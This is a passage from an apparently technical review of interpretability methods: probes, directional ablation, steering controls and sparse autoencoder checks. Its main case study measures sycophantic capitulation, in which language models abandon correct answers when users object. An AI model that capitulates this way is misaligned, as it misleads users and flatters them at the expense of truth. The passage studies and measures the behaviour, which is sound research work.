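In Qwen-7B, flips fell by about 27%, or roughly 29 fewer in 600 episodes. Abandonments also fell slightly, from 2.0% to 1.5%, so the drop in flips was not due to the model avoiding the question more often. But nearly three quarters of the flips remained, and the researchers do not claim to have found the whole mechanism.

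They summarise the three results as "Probe quality, not statistical significance, predicts causal relevance." The direction in Qwen-1.5B was statistically significant, but removing it had no detectable effect. Removing the one in Llama-8B, which exceeded the 0.70 threshold by only 0.010, also had no detectable effect. Only Qwen-7B's direction was comfortably above the threshold, and it was the only one whose removal clearly reduced flips.

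### Does the margin over the gate predict the effect?

The estimated effect does not rise steadily with the AUROC. From the lowest AUROC to the highest, removing the direction changed flips by an estimated −2.1, +1.4 and −4.8 points. The first direction failed the gate, yet removing it lowered flips, while removing the second, which barely passed, raised them. Even a perfect ordering would have been weak evidence, because three effects unrelated to the AUROC would fall into the predicted order one time in six.

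The argument therefore depends on one effect being significant while the other two are not. Inferring a difference between effects this way is a common mistake, because a significant result and a non-significant one may not differ significantly from each other. *It's not just p=0.048 vs. p=0.052* (2019), a post on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, gives the example of two identical experiments with p-values of 0.005 and 0.2. Most researchers would call the first strong evidence and ignore the second, but the difference between the two estimates is only about 1.1 times its standard error.

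A 95% interval is about 3.92 standard errors wide, so the standard errors are 1.8 points for Qwen-7B, 1.7 for Llama-8B and 2.0 for Qwen-1.5B. If the estimates are independent, the standard error of the difference between two of them is √(SE₁² + SE₂²).

| Comparison | Difference in points | Standard error | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-7B and Qwen-1.5B | 2.7 | 2.7 | 1.0 |
| Qwen-7B and Llama-8B | 6.2 | 2.5 | 2.5 |

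The effects in the two Qwen models are not statistically distinguishable. The interval for Qwen-1.5B includes −4.8, the effect found in Qwen-7B, so the study has not shown that removing the failed direction does nothing. Measuring the effects relative to each model's original flip rate makes the difference larger (9% against 27%), but it is still only about 1.4 standard errors. If the true difference is 2.7 points, a study would need about eight times as many questions to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

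Qwen-7B and Llama-8B do seem to differ, although excluding abandonments in Llama-8B, instead of counting them as non-flips, lowers the ratio from 2.5 to about 1.8. Both directions passed the gate, so this comparison is evidence that a direction can pass and still have little or no causal effect. It is much weaker evidence that the AUROC explains the difference in effect, because the models also differ in family and training.

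Qwen-7B's direction may not be the better of the two. Aamir and Bin Adil give no intervals for the AUROC, but the null thresholds imply that it varies by chance by about 0.04 in Qwen-7B and 0.05 in Llama-8B. The gap between 0.778 and 0.710 is therefore only about one standard error of the difference. Each figure is also the highest across all layers, which tends to make a marginal pass like Llama-8B's look stronger than it is.

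The pre-registration required a fourth ablation, on Qwen-14B, once that model passed the gate, but the researchers deferred it under a spending limit they had also set in advance. They predict no effect, because Qwen-14B passed only narrowly, at 0.720. Finding no effect would fit their rule, but it would fit equally well with Qwen-7B being a special case. A better test would ablate directions of varying quality in the same model, for example by fitting some of them on fewer questions.

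The evidence that the ablation changed something in Qwen-7B is better. The estimate is about 2.7 standard errors from zero and remains significant after correcting for three ablations. However, nobody ablated a random direction in Qwen-7B. The negative control was Qwen-1.5B's failed direction, and a result in one model doesn't show how sensitive another is to losing an arbitrary direction. Tiwari and colleagues removed their random features from the same model as the selected ones.

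Arbitrary changes to a model may themselves affect how often it capitulates. In *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads*, Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues (2026) added random directions to the outputs of attention heads as a baseline. Flips fell from 51.7% to 42.7% in Llama-3.2-3B and rose from 40.7% to 45.1% in Gemma-3-4B. The percentages are consistent with a test set of 164 questions, with only about 86 correct first answers per model, so both changes could be due to chance. Still, without the same baseline in Qwen-7B, it is hard to know how much of the 4.8 points comes from removing this particular direction.

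The label "capitulation" also needs another test. Aamir and Bin Adil report the ablation's effect only on answers that were correct at first. If the ablation made Qwen-7B less willing to change any answer, the model would also have corrected fewer of its wrong answers, and the direction would be more about changing answers than about giving in. Tiwari and colleagues found a one-sided shift of this kind in their true-or-false task. When they removed the selected features in a test on 800 statements, 86 answers changed from "True" to "False" and only 4 changed the other way, and the model became no more accurate.

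### Evidence from steering

Studies of steering, in which researchers add a direction instead of removing it, have tested the link between detection and effect on many more behaviours. Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, covered 38 datasets on personas, truthfulness and safety in six models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. They measured separation with a signal-to-noise ratio,

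SNR = |μ|² / (total variance of the positive examples + total variance of the negative examples)

where μ is the difference between the two averages. For the effect, they added multiples of μ to the activations and measured how steeply the model's preference for the target answer rose. Across datasets and layers the two measures had a correlation of 0.76, and it stayed at 0.74 after a control for either dataset or layer.

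Part of this correlation may be an artifact of the length of μ. If the researchers add μ at its full length, as is usual with this method, a longer μ raises the SNR and also changes the activations more for the same multiplier. Ablation doesn't have this problem, because projecting out a direction does not depend on the vector's length.

Their second experiment suggests why detection strength and causal effect might be correlated. They created artificial activations with a known feature direction and estimated that direction from examples. The SNR had a correlation of 0.91 with how closely the estimate matched the true direction. A poor estimate would also weaken an ablation. If the model uses a direction v and the estimate r has a cosine similarity of c with it, projecting out r leaves a fraction 1 − c² of the original amount along v. For example, with v = (1, 0) and r = (0.6, 0.8), the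 cosine similarity is 0.6 and the ablation turns (5, 0) into (3.2, −2.4), so 64% of the component along v remains, compared with 91% at a cosine similarity of 0.3.

On this account, a badly estimated direction can cause both a low AUROC and a weak ablation effect. Qwen-1.5B might have a direction that matters for capitulation, but 61 questions might have been too few to find it accurately. If so, more data would improve both the detection and the ablation. Even then, a high AUROC would not guarantee an effect, because the model might not use a direction that is estimated well.

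Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, also found, across 36 datasets and one Llama 2 model, that steering was more reliable where the examples were better separated. In contrast, Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, found no relationship across 50 behaviours in Llama-3.1-8B (r = −0.045). Their result is hard to interpret because they describe the separation measure once as a difference in activations and once as a difference in trait scores. They also measured how strongly the steered model showed each trait rather than how much steering had changed it, so a trait that Llama shows without steering would score well.

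AUROC in particular may be a poor predictor because it cannot exceed 1. Once many directions score close to 1, the remaining differences between them are little help in predicting their effects. In *PoolBench* (Agarwal, 2026), a benchmark with 17 concepts and three models, six concepts had an average AUROC above 0.90 however Agarwal combined the tokens of a passage. Yet steering mostly changed the measured frequency of a concept in the model's writing by less than 0.05 per token.

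The closest counterexample to a simple link between detection and causal effect is a probe for capitulation itself. Genadi and colleagues trained it on the residual stream of Gemma-3-4B, and it identified capitulation with 99.6% accuracy, but steering against its direction left the flip rate at 41.2%, compared with 40.7% without steering. The accuracy may be misleading because the example transcripts include the model's second answer, so the probe may have detected capitulation from that reply. Aamir and Bin Adil used activations from before the reply began, which is a harder task and probably explains much of the gap between that accuracy and their own modest scores.

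### The attention heads

Genadi and colleagues had more success with attention heads. Steering a selection of heads lowered flips in Llama-3.2-3B from 51.7% to 25.0%, far more than random directions did. In Gemma, flips fell from 40.7% to 34.4%, which is within the range of chance for a test of that size. Aamir and Bin Adil therefore checked whether single heads carried a capitulation signal that the residual stream did not. They scored every head in every model and compared the best head's score with the 95th percentile of the best scores from 200 shuffles.

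| Model | Heads | Best head's AUROC | Threshold for the best head | Heads above it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-0.5B | 336 | 0.742 | 0.742 | 0 |
| Qwen-1.5B | 336 | 0.677 | 0.678 | 0 |
| Qwen-3B | 576 | 0.706 | 0.700 | 3 |
| Qwen-7B | 784 | 0.840 | 0.821 | 12 |
| Qwen-14B | 1,920 | 0.800 | 0.781 | 4 |
| Llama-1B | 512 | 0.645 | 0.649 | 0 |
| Llama-3B | 672 | 0.650 | 0.655 | 0 |
| Llama-8B | 1,024 | 0.716 | 0.701 | 6 |

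The best head scored higher than the residual stream in seven of the eight models, but mostly because it was chosen from hundreds of heads. Heads above the threshold appeared mainly in the models that had already passed with the residual stream. The exception was Qwen-3B, whose three heads were in layers 2, 29 and 35 of 36. Aamir and Bin Adil regard these as noise, which is plausible, since at least one of five models without a real signal would pass this way about a quarter of the time.

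Qwen-3B was also the only model to officially pass the head-level gate. The three largest models failed only because the gate also applied the mean-plus-two-standard-deviations rule to each head separately, and heavy-tailed nulls made that rule too strict. In Qwen-7B, the typical null standard deviation was about 0.11, twice that in Qwen-3B. For 150 of Qwen-7B's 784 heads, the single-head threshold was higher than the threshold for the best of all heads, when it should have been lower. The best head was more than twice as active as the median head, which counts against the researchers' initial suspicion that heads with almost no activity were the cause. They recommend dropping the single-head threshold in future scans.

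The scan is also a reason for caution about the direction in Qwen-7B. In the model's first layer, 57.1% of heads exceeded their own thresholds, compared with 25.0% in the middle third of the network. Heads this early probably respond to the wording of the objection, which matching by question does not control for. Plain doubt caused many more flips than distress did in this model, so recognising plain doubt was enough to predict flips better than chance.

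As a check, Aamir and Bin Adil fitted a separate direction for each kind of objection, so that the kind could not differ between flips and holds. The cosine similarities between these directions were all positive, which suggests that the directions share something besides the wording. The lowest similarity was 0.10 in Qwen-7B, compared with 0.35 in Llama-8B and 0.44 in Qwen-14B. The lowest values involved distress, which had only 11 flips to fit on. The check was not pre-registered, and it dropped the matching by question, so difficulty could explain some of the similarity.

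### Precision, wording and grading

Besides the heavy-tailed null, Aamir and Bin Adil describe four other measurement hazards, including numerical precision. Researchers often run models with 16-bit numbers to save memory. Aamir and Bin Adil required 95% of episodes to receive the same label as in 32-bit arithmetic, but only 88.4% did with bfloat16 and 89.6% with float16. They therefore ran the whole study in 32-bit, which limited them to models of up to about 14B parameters.

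Du, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, explain how such small rounding errors can change an answer. Under greedy decoding, a model always outputs its highest-scoring token. If the top two tokens are almost tied, rounding can determine which one the model outputs, and all the later text depends on that choice. Between 49% and 100% of outputs differed between the two 16-bit formats, depending on the model and task. With Qwen2.5-3B on school mathematics, 19% of answers changed from right to wrong or the reverse. An ablation also disturbs the scores slightly, so some episodes will change their label whichever direction a researcher removes. These changes may largely cancel out in the overall flip rate, and a random-direction control would show whether they do.

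The way researchers count abandonments can also change a comparison. In Qwen-1.5B, 15 questions produced a flip after distress but not after plain doubt, and 37 did the reverse, an odds ratio of 0.41. Counting abandonments together with flips changed the ratio to 1.47, which was not significant (p = 0.079). A clear result therefore disappeared rather than reversed, although Aamir and Bin Adil call the two conclusions opposite. In Qwen-7B and Llama-8B, the direction of the difference was the same under both methods. Plain doubt caused more flips in Qwen-7B (49 questions against 15), and distress caused more in Llama-8B (45 against 19).

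An objection's effect also depends on its wording. In the earlier study, distress was much more effective than plain doubt in Llama-1B, with an odds ratio of 4.0. With five wordings of each objection, the ratio was 0.86, so the earlier result reflected the particular sentences used. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (Huang and Zhang, 2026) found a similar dependence in much larger models. It compared objections that assert the opposite answer with objections that only express doubt, and the rankings of ten models under the two kinds were almost unrelated (an average rank correlation of −0.01). One assertion raised GPT-5-mini's rate of changed answers by 38.1 points, while a mild expression of doubt raised it by 4.7.

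Huang and Zhang subtract the rate at which a model changes its answer when they delete the objection and ask again. Aamir and Bin Adil's flip rates have no such baseline, so some of their flips may have been unrelated to the objection, and the ablation in Qwen-7B could have reduced those flips.

Some wordings also caused a kind of abandonment that the researchers had not intended. Their original sentences led to abandonment in 0.9% of episodes, but three of the four new sets of wordings did in 25% to 30%. The new wordings often left out the request to reconsider, and the models responded to the framing of the objection instead of the question. When a user said that the model's friends disagreed, a model might reply that it had no friends. A second round of grading put 50.0% to 98.6% of abandonments in this category, depending on the model, and did not change the number of flips.

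Ablation changes activations during a run, which required a different program from the one used for the main behavioural results. Llama-8B got stuck repeating itself in 13% of episodes in the ablation program, compared with under 1% in the main one. This happened in exactly 94 episodes with the ablation and 94 without it, so it probably did not bias the comparison. Even if those episodes could show no effect, they would shrink the measured effect by only about an eighth. However, the model behaved differently in the ablation test than in the main results.

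Finally, all these figures depend on the judge. One of the researchers graded 200 episodes without seeing its verdicts and agreed with it on 81.0%. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement expected by chance, was 0.707, just above the required 0.70. The researcher agreed with 26 of the 29 answers that the judge marked as withdrawn. However, the judge marked as wrong 14 of the 92 answers (15%) that the researcher accepted as correct. That last rate must be lower in Qwen-7B, whose total flip rate after ablation was only 13.0%, but the sample came only from Qwen-1.5B and Llama-1B, so the rate in the larger models is unknown.

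If the judge makes errors at the same rates with and without an ablation, those errors shrink the measured effect. Suppose it marks a fraction *a* of holds as flips and a fraction *b* of flips as holds. The measured difference is then the true difference multiplied by 1 − *a* − *b*. Compared with the human grades, *a* was about 15% and *b* about 8%, so a true effect of 6.2 points would measure about 4.8. The same errors would make it harder to detect an effect in the two models where the study found none.

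## When an ablation effect misleads, and the controls that catch it

Aamir and Bin Adil did not remove a random direction from Qwen-7B for comparison, so the direction they chose may not explain the whole drop in capitulation. The cause is also uncertain in many other successful ablations. The behaviour may have changed because the ablation damaged the model in general, because the replacement value disrupted it, or because the component has a different function from the one researchers attributed to it. An ablation can also change behaviour by activating a part of the network that is normally idle.

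### General damage

An ablation that makes a model worse at everything also makes it worse at the task under study. Testing the altered model on unrelated tasks can catch this, but the result depends on which tasks are used. Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, steered four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters towards and away from seven behaviours, at strengths chosen to keep the drop on three general benchmarks within 3 percentage points. At those strengths, accuracy on GSM8K's school mathematics problems still fell by an average of 10.2 points, and perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, rose by 6.6%. The mathematics test had only 64 questions, and only 14 of the 56 conditions showed a clear drop individually. Still, a researcher who checked only the three benchmarks would have thought the steering nearly harmless.

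Damage can also come from activations unlike any seen in training. Li and Janson's comparison of replacement values showed how much of zero ablation's apparent effect can come from the zero itself. Large changes early in the network carry a similar risk. Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026), in *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, added directions meant to make Qwen3-4B decline to answer more or less often. Adding them in the early layers often made the output collapse, for example into repeated tokens, so they excluded those layers. If they had only counted how often the model declined, they could have mistaken the collapse for an effect on abstention.

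### Real effects with the wrong label

A direction can have a large and specific effect without representing what the researcher thinks it does. In *What Does Activation Steering Control?*, Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026) built directions from multiple-choice questions about social norms in which A stood for "taboo", B for "normal" and C for "expected". A direction from "taboo" to "expected" raises the score of answer C, but it could represent the idea of something expected or just the letter C.

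Gao and colleagues tested this by keeping their directions fixed and reassigning the letters. When A stood for "expected", B for "taboo" and C for "normal", the directions moved the scores by 3.00 towards the original letter and by 0.33 away from the original meaning. The effect followed the letter rather than the meaning under all five reassignments. The part of each direction to which the choice of letter is most sensitive held only 15.4% of the squared length but retained 96.3% of the effect. On another dataset, of moral judgements, the effect followed the meaning instead. But an ablation scored on multiple-choice questions has the same weakness, because removing "C" lowers the score just as removing "expected" would.

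Farina, Esmeraldo and colleagues (2026) ran into a similar problem in *Translating Inference-Time Control to Radiology Vision-Language Models*, when they tried to improve how three models detect pneumonia in chest X-rays. In MedGemma-4B, a pneumonia direction raised the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, from 0.576 to 0.868. A direction built only from yes-style and no-style phrasing raised it to 0.873, so the gain had little to do with pneumonia. Both directions seem to have shifted the model's general tendency to answer yes. When each condition had its own cut-off for a positive answer, the unsteered model scored 0.891 and the model with the pneumonia direction scored 0.885.

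In another model, NV-Reason, the gain remained after this correction, with steering raising the score from 0.769 to 0.862. However, the baseline of 0.769 was very weak. Answering "yes" every time would give the same score, because 390 of the 624 test images were labelled as pneumonia.

Reversing the situation is another way to test a label. *SteerCheck* (Luo, Liang and Xuan, 2026) tested directions meant to stop models from agreeing with users at the expense of the truth. It used 64 facts, each with one user who had the fact wrong and one who had it right. In all four combinations of two models and two scoring methods, the directions improved the score when the user was wrong. In three of the four, they also lowered it when the user was right, which suggests that they made the model disagree more in general. When people rated the models' free-form answers, however, DeepSeek-V2-Lite's correct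 answers to mistaken users rose by 17 points with no detectable loss for users who were right, while Qwen3-14B showed no clear improvement.

### A pathway that is normally idle

The strangest way for an ablation to mislead is easiest to see in a toy network. Suppose a layer has three coordinates, the input x is either 1 or −1, and the activation is h = (x, 0, x). The next layer computes

output = 2h₂ + h₃

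so the output is always x. The third coordinate does all the work. The first also contains x, but nothing reads it. The second could affect the output strongly, but it is always zero.

Now take the direction v = (1, 1, 0)/√2, which leaves out the third coordinate altogether. Its dot product with h is x/√2, so it separates the two inputs perfectly. Projecting it out gives

h′ = (x, 0, x) − (x/2)(1, 1, 0) = (x/2, −x/2, x)

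and the output becomes 2(−x/2) + x = 0. The ablation has abolished the behaviour without touching the coordinate that produces it. It did so by writing −x/2 into the idle coordinate, where it cancels the real signal. Ablating the first coordinate alone changes nothing, and neither does ablating the second.

Activation patching gives the same false result. If the input is 1 and the researcher replaces the value along v with the value from a run with input −1, the activation becomes (0, −1, 1) and the output is −1, just as it would be if the input were −1.

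Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) described this problem, which they called an interpretability illusion, in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* and demonstrated it in language models, including on the "Mary and John" task. Wu, Geiger and colleagues replied in 2024 that explanations most people would find reasonable also count as illusions under this definition. The toy network shows why the matter is debatable. Its output is a plain sum, so one can also split h into its part along v, which contributes x to the output, and the remainder, which contributes zero. By this split, v accounts for the whole output. The objection to crediting v is that the split involves a coordinate that is never active when the network runs normally.

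A researcher who knows the weights can check for this problem by splitting v into the part that later layers read and the part they don't, then ablating only the part they read. In the toy network, that part is the second coordinate, and ablating it has no effect. The check suits MLP neurons particularly well. In GPT-2-small, 3,072 neurons write to a residual stream with 768 dimensions, so at least 2,304 dimensions of neuron activity affect nothing. The check is harder in the residual stream because so many later components read from it.

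The risk of a misleading result also depends on how the direction was found. An idle coordinate has the same average in both groups of prompts, so its entry in the difference of means is zero. In the toy network, that difference is (2, 0, 2). The risk is greatest with methods that search for whichever direction changes the output most.

### Five attention heads in GPT-2

Juli Huang's October 2026 audit of GPT-2-small, *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, shows how controls can narrow a conclusion. It began with the misplaced hook described earlier (a hook is code that changes activations while the network runs), an error Huang had found in existing code. The effects measured with this hook were nearly uncorrelated with the correct ones. In DistilGPT2, a smaller related model, the correlation was 0.001, and the two lists of top five heads again had nothing in common.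 Huang's remedy was to run automatic tests before the experiment to confirm that the hook changes only the chosen head.

Using a correct hook, Huang ablated each of the 144 heads in turn while the model completed repeated word sequences. The model saw four common words, then the first three again, and had to supply the fourth. The comparison task was adding two numbers from 1 to 20.

Accuracy was a poor measure for both tasks. GPT-2-small got 0.0% of the sums right, so no ablation could lower its accuracy. It completed 99.5% of the word sequences correctly, but an ablation lowers that figure only if another word becomes more probable than the correct one. Huang therefore measured the log-probability of the correct answer, which averaged −0.83 for the word sequences, or a typical probability of about 44%. An ablation could reduce this to 30% without changing accuracy, as long as every other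 word stayed below 30%.

Huang chose the five most important heads on 100 sequences and measured them on another 100. Ablating one of these heads lowered the log-probability of the correct word by 0.412 on average, which cuts its probability by about a third. Huang also drew 1,000 random sets of five heads, whose average effect was 0.029, and another 1,000 with the same number of heads from each layer as the chosen five, whose average effect was 0.051. No draw of either kind reached 0.412, so p = 0.001 for both. These controls needed no extra runs of the model because Huang had already measured every head.

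The effect is therefore real and far larger than an arbitrary head would produce. But ablating the same five heads also lowered the log-probability of the correct sum in arithmetic by about 0.27, roughly two thirds of the effect on copying. The difference between the two effects was only 0.139, and random sets of heads showed a difference at least that large often enough to give p = 0.078. Huang then repeated the experiment once with 500 examples, as planned in advance. If the heads were specific to copying, the larger sample should have made this clearer, but the difference shrank to 0.056 and p rose to 0.274.

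Three of the five heads are in the first layer, where a head can read only the words and their positions. That fits a general role in processing text, although such heads could also supply information that later heads need for copying. In DistilGPT2, the chosen heads did pass the specificity test (p = 0.001).

Arithmetic is not an ideal comparison, because GPT-2-small can't do it. The log-probability the model assigns to the correct sum may mostly reflect how likely it is to output any number. A second task that the model performs well would have been a better test. Huang also used only zero ablation, so some of the measured effect may come from activations that don't normally occur in the model.

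### Controls from weakest to strongest

A control repeats the intervention with something that should not carry the property. Most of the recent evidence on controls comes from steering, where the researcher adds a direction, but the same controls apply to directional ablation.

| Control | What it rules out | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| One random direction | Every disturbance has the same effect | The one direction may be unusual |
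| Many random directions of the same length | The effect is typical of random directions | The chosen direction may simply hold more of the activation |
| Random directions with the same variance | The effect comes from the amount of activity changed | The method may favour effective directions whatever the labels |
| Directions from shuffled labels | The examples and the method produce the effect without the labels | The labels may coincide with another property |
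| Random directions that disrupt unrelated outputs equally | The effect is general disruption | The direction may have the wrong label |

Jung, Kim and colleagues (2026) used the weakest of these controls in *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs*. When they steered a model towards stories with more social events, they compared their direction with one fixed random direction perpendicular to it. This comparison can show that a model reacts to every disturbance in the same way. But by the permutation formula, one random direction cannot give a p-value below 0.5.

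Testing many random directions shows how much their effects vary, which depends heavily on the model and the behaviour. Itai and colleagues report that random vectors had no effect on abstention. In the X-ray study, by contrast, Farina and colleagues tried 20 random directions for each setting, and in the model CheXOne the effects of all three of their chosen directions fell within or near the random range.

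Matching random directions to the chosen one by length is a weak control for an ablation. They are all unit vectors, but projecting them out can remove different amounts. In a residual stream with 4,000 dimensions, a random direction holds on average 1/4,000 of the squared length, so projecting it out changes almost nothing. A difference-of-means direction may hold a hundred times as much. The researcher can match the amount removed by drawing random directions along which the activations vary as much as they do along the chosen one, or by subtracting the same amount along a random direction. Gao and colleagues used ten random controls matched to the covariance of the activations. But Reblitz-Richardson found in Qwen that such directions can all point nearly the same way when one dimension dominates.

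With matched pairs, shuffling the labels means flipping the sign of each pair's difference at random before averaging. The resulting direction is often far from random, even though this seems the fairest comparison. Suppose there are two pairs, with differences (3, 1) and (3, −1). Their sum is (6, 0). If both signs flip, the sum is (−6, 0), and if only one flips, it is (0, 2) or (0, −2). So half of the shuffles reproduce the original direction or its opposite. Directional ablation has the same effect in either case, because projecting out r removes the same component as projecting out −r.

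More pairs do not solve this. Shuffling makes the average shorter, but the researcher then rescales it to the original length. Luo and colleagues show that the spread of the cosine similarity between shuffled and original directions is approximately

A = √(average of (dᵢ·u)²) / √(average of |dᵢ|²)

where dᵢ is the difference for pair i and u is the original direction. The number of pairs cancels out. A is large whenever the individual differences lie mostly along u, in either sense. In their main example it was 0.61, and a quarter of the shuffled directions had a cosine similarity above 0.5 with the real one. They recommend reporting A with any shuffled-label control, since it takes one line of algebra and no further runs of the model.

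The last control matches the damage to unrelated outputs. The researcher measures how much a direction changes the model's next-token probabilities on neutral prompts, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL = sum over tokens of p(token) × log(p(token)/q(token))

Here p is the probability before the intervention and q the probability after it. The researcher then scales each random direction until it produces the same KL divergence as the real one. This is fairer than matching length, because a model may be ten times as sensitive to one direction as to another of the same length. If the real direction still has a larger effect on the target behaviour, general disruption is a poor explanation, although the neutral prompts may not detect all of it.

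### How hard the controls are to beat

Luo and colleagues compared a direction against sycophancy in Qwen3-14B with three kinds of control, using 320 directions of each kind and equal KL divergence for all. The real direction moved the model's preference between two answers by 4.23.

| Control directions | 95th percentile of their effects | As a share of the real effect | Directions that beat the real one |
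|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 2.35 | 56% | 0 of 320 |
| Random, within the eight axes of greatest variance | 3.84 | 91% | 0 of 320 |
| Shuffled labels | 4.12 | 97% | 4 of 320 |

Even the purely random directions had an average effect of 1.12, or 26.5% of the real direction's effect. Without a random control, researchers could therefore credit a direction with a sizeable effect that almost any direction would have had.

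The direction narrowly failed the comparison with shuffled labels. Its p-value was 0.016, above the 0.01 threshold that Luo and colleagues had set in advance but below the usual 0.05. All four shuffled directions that beat it had a cosine similarity above 0.80 with it. Because they were near copies, their success is only weak evidence against the original.

Luo and colleagues sorted all 960 control directions by their similarity to the real one. Those with a cosine similarity of about 0.3 had 73% of its effect, and those at about 0.5 had 85%, which counts against the idea that the real direction is the only one that matters. These figures pool three kinds of direction and come from one layer of one model, but they suggest that a direction can have a larger effect than hundreds of random ones and still only roughly approximate whatever the model uses. Subtracting the real direction moved the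 preference by 3.90 the other way, which general damage would not explain.

Raj tested similar controls in 109 settings across the four models, with 20 directions of each kind per setting. The real directions raised the probability of the intended answer by 12.4 points on average.

| Control directions | Average effect in points | Settings in which the real direction beat the control's 97.5th percentile |
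|---|---|---|
| Random, same length | 0.1 | 96% |
| Shuffled labels | 0.1 | 72% |
| Random, same KL divergence | 0.3 | 84% |

All three controls have averages close to zero, but these can hide real effects because Raj steered in both directions and counted movement in the intended direction as positive. If random disturbances always pushed a model towards "yes", for example, they would count for the steering in half of the settings and against it in the other half, and so would roughly cancel out. The last column is more informative. Shuffled labels were the hardest control to beat, as in Luo and colleagues' study, and probably for the same reason. Some shuffled directions point along the real one and others point against it, so their effects are large but average out.

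The order of these controls from weak to strong is only approximate. A control based on shuffled labels can be too strict because it may contain the direction being tested, and a control based on KL divergence depends on which neutral prompts are used.

None of these controls would have caught the mislabelled directions. A direction for the letter C should easily beat random directions on a multiple-choice test. It might also beat shuffled labels, because if each letter always stands for the same answer, shuffling the answers also shuffles the letters. Detecting that kind of error requires a new contrast, such as reassigning the letters or changing which user is right.

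### Sparse autoencoders with random parts

Researchers often defend sparse autoencoders by showing that edits to their features change a model's output as predicted. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested how much this proves. They randomised parts of the autoencoder and left the transformer unchanged, whereas Heap and colleagues had randomised the transformer.

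An autoencoder has an encoder, which computes how active each feature is, and a decoder, which holds the features' directions. Korznikov and colleagues trained one version with the decoder fixed at random directions and another with the encoder's weights fixed. In a third, "soft-frozen" version, the decoder's directions could move during training but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting points.

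The causal test was RAVEL, a benchmark of factual edits. To edit "Paris is in France", the researcher trains a mask to select some of the features of "Tokyo", then copies those into "Paris". A good edit makes the model place Paris in Japan but leaves other facts unchanged, such as the language spoken in Paris. The score is the average of the success rates at changing the target fact and preserving the others.

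| Autoencoder (Gemma-2-2B, layer 12) | RAVEL score |
|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.73 |
| Fixed random encoder | 0.64 |
| Fixed random decoder | 0.56 |

The soft-frozen version matched the trained one, and Korznikov and colleagues conclude that a good score on such benchmarks is not enough to show that an autoencoder has found meaningful features. That conclusion is sound, but calling the soft-frozen directions nearly random is an overstatement. A unit vector with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point r can be written as 0.8r + 0.6f, where f is a unit vector perpendicular to r. Training can set f to any such vector, so each direction can have a cosine similarity of 0.6 with a real feature. For two random directions in that model's 2,304 dimensions, the typical value is 0.02.

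The results with tighter limits are consistent with this interpretation. The score was 0.71 with a minimum similarity of 0.90 and 0.68 with a minimum of 0.95, compared with 0.56 when the directions were fixed. Scores varied by about 0.03 to 0.05 between random seeds, so the effect of each tightening is uncertain, but the fully fixed decoder was clearly worse. The trained autoencoders scored significantly higher on causal editing in 20 of the 30 comparisons that Korznikov and colleagues made.

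At a later layer of Gemma and in Llama-3-8B, all versions scored between 0.48 and 0.53. An edit that changes nothing would also score about 0.5, because it fails to move Paris but leaves every other fact intact. One of the random versions in Llama explained none of the variation in the activations and still scored 0.485. The test had probably stopped working at those layers, in which case the equal scores there provide no evidence about the features, including whether training makes a difference.

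*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* now makes more modest claims. An earlier abstract concluded that current autoencoders "do not reliably decompose models' internal mechanisms". The later version attributes the problem to the evaluation metrics and explicitly makes no judgement about sparse autoencoders in general.

Noise does not seem to be the main problem with RAVEL. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, ran it five times on one autoencoder, and the combined score had a standard deviation of only 0.001. This repeatability does not show that the score measures the right thing. Chanin checked other benchmarks against artificial data with known features, but RAVEL cannot be checked this way because it needs a real language model to edit.

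Another causal test does separate trained features from random ones. Karl Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, trained five autoencoders from different random seeds on the same layer of an image model. Li paired each feature with its closest counterpart in another autoencoder, ablated the two separately and compared how the image model's output changed. If δ is the change from the first ablation and δ′ the change from the second, the pair passes when

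sum of |δ′ − δ|² / sum of |δ|² ≤ 0.25

Between 12% and 70% of pairs passed, depending on the model, layer and autoencoder size. When Li matched the same trained features to an autoencoder with a fixed random decoder, no pair passed.

The zero is less impressive than it looks, because a set of random directions will rarely contain a close match for a trained feature, and ablating two very different directions is unlikely to produce the same change. Li also did not test soft-frozen decoders, which had done so well on RAVEL. The figures for trained autoencoders are more useful. Some features recur when training is repeated, but in the worst setting 88% of ablations had no close equivalent in the other autoencoder. A claim based on ablating one feature from one autoencoder may therefore depend on the random seed.

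Counting causally important features can mislead in a similar way, because the count can be large just because many features are active. *Causal Dimensionality of Transformer Representations* (2026) estimated each feature's effect on the output and counted the features whose effect exceeded a threshold. A trained autoencoder had 328 such features. Replacing its decoder with random directions still left 225, while replacing its encoder with a random one raised the count to 3,040, because almost every feature was then active.

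Random directions are also a weak baseline for features that do carry information. *A survey detection channel overrides the pixels in an astronomical foundation model* (2026) steered a model of astronomical images with features from 15 autoencoders. All 15 beat random directions of the same length, but 13 did worse than a simple difference of means. Autoencoders that differed only in random seed varied by up to 18.4 percentage points, which is more than the advantage a researcher would typically hope to show.

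## When an ablation shows no effect

An ablation can leave behaviour unchanged even if the model uses what the researcher tried to remove. The information may still be in the activations, or other components may have offset its loss. Some experiments also could not have detected an effect, however large.

### A second copy of the information

In *Refit the Probe*, Yuhang Jiang illustrates the first problem with a small example. Suppose a property y is either 1 or −1 and an activation contains it twice, so h = (y, y). If a probe uses only the first coordinate, ablating its direction gives h′ = (0, y). The old probe fails, but a new probe trained on h′ can read y perfectly from the second coordinate.

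The effect on behaviour depends on which coordinate the later layers read. If they read the second, the ablation has no effect, even if the model depends entirely on y. If they read the first, the behaviour collapses even though y is still available. Neither result shows whether the model needs y. If the later layers read both copies, the output may be overdetermined, as with the OR gate described earlier.

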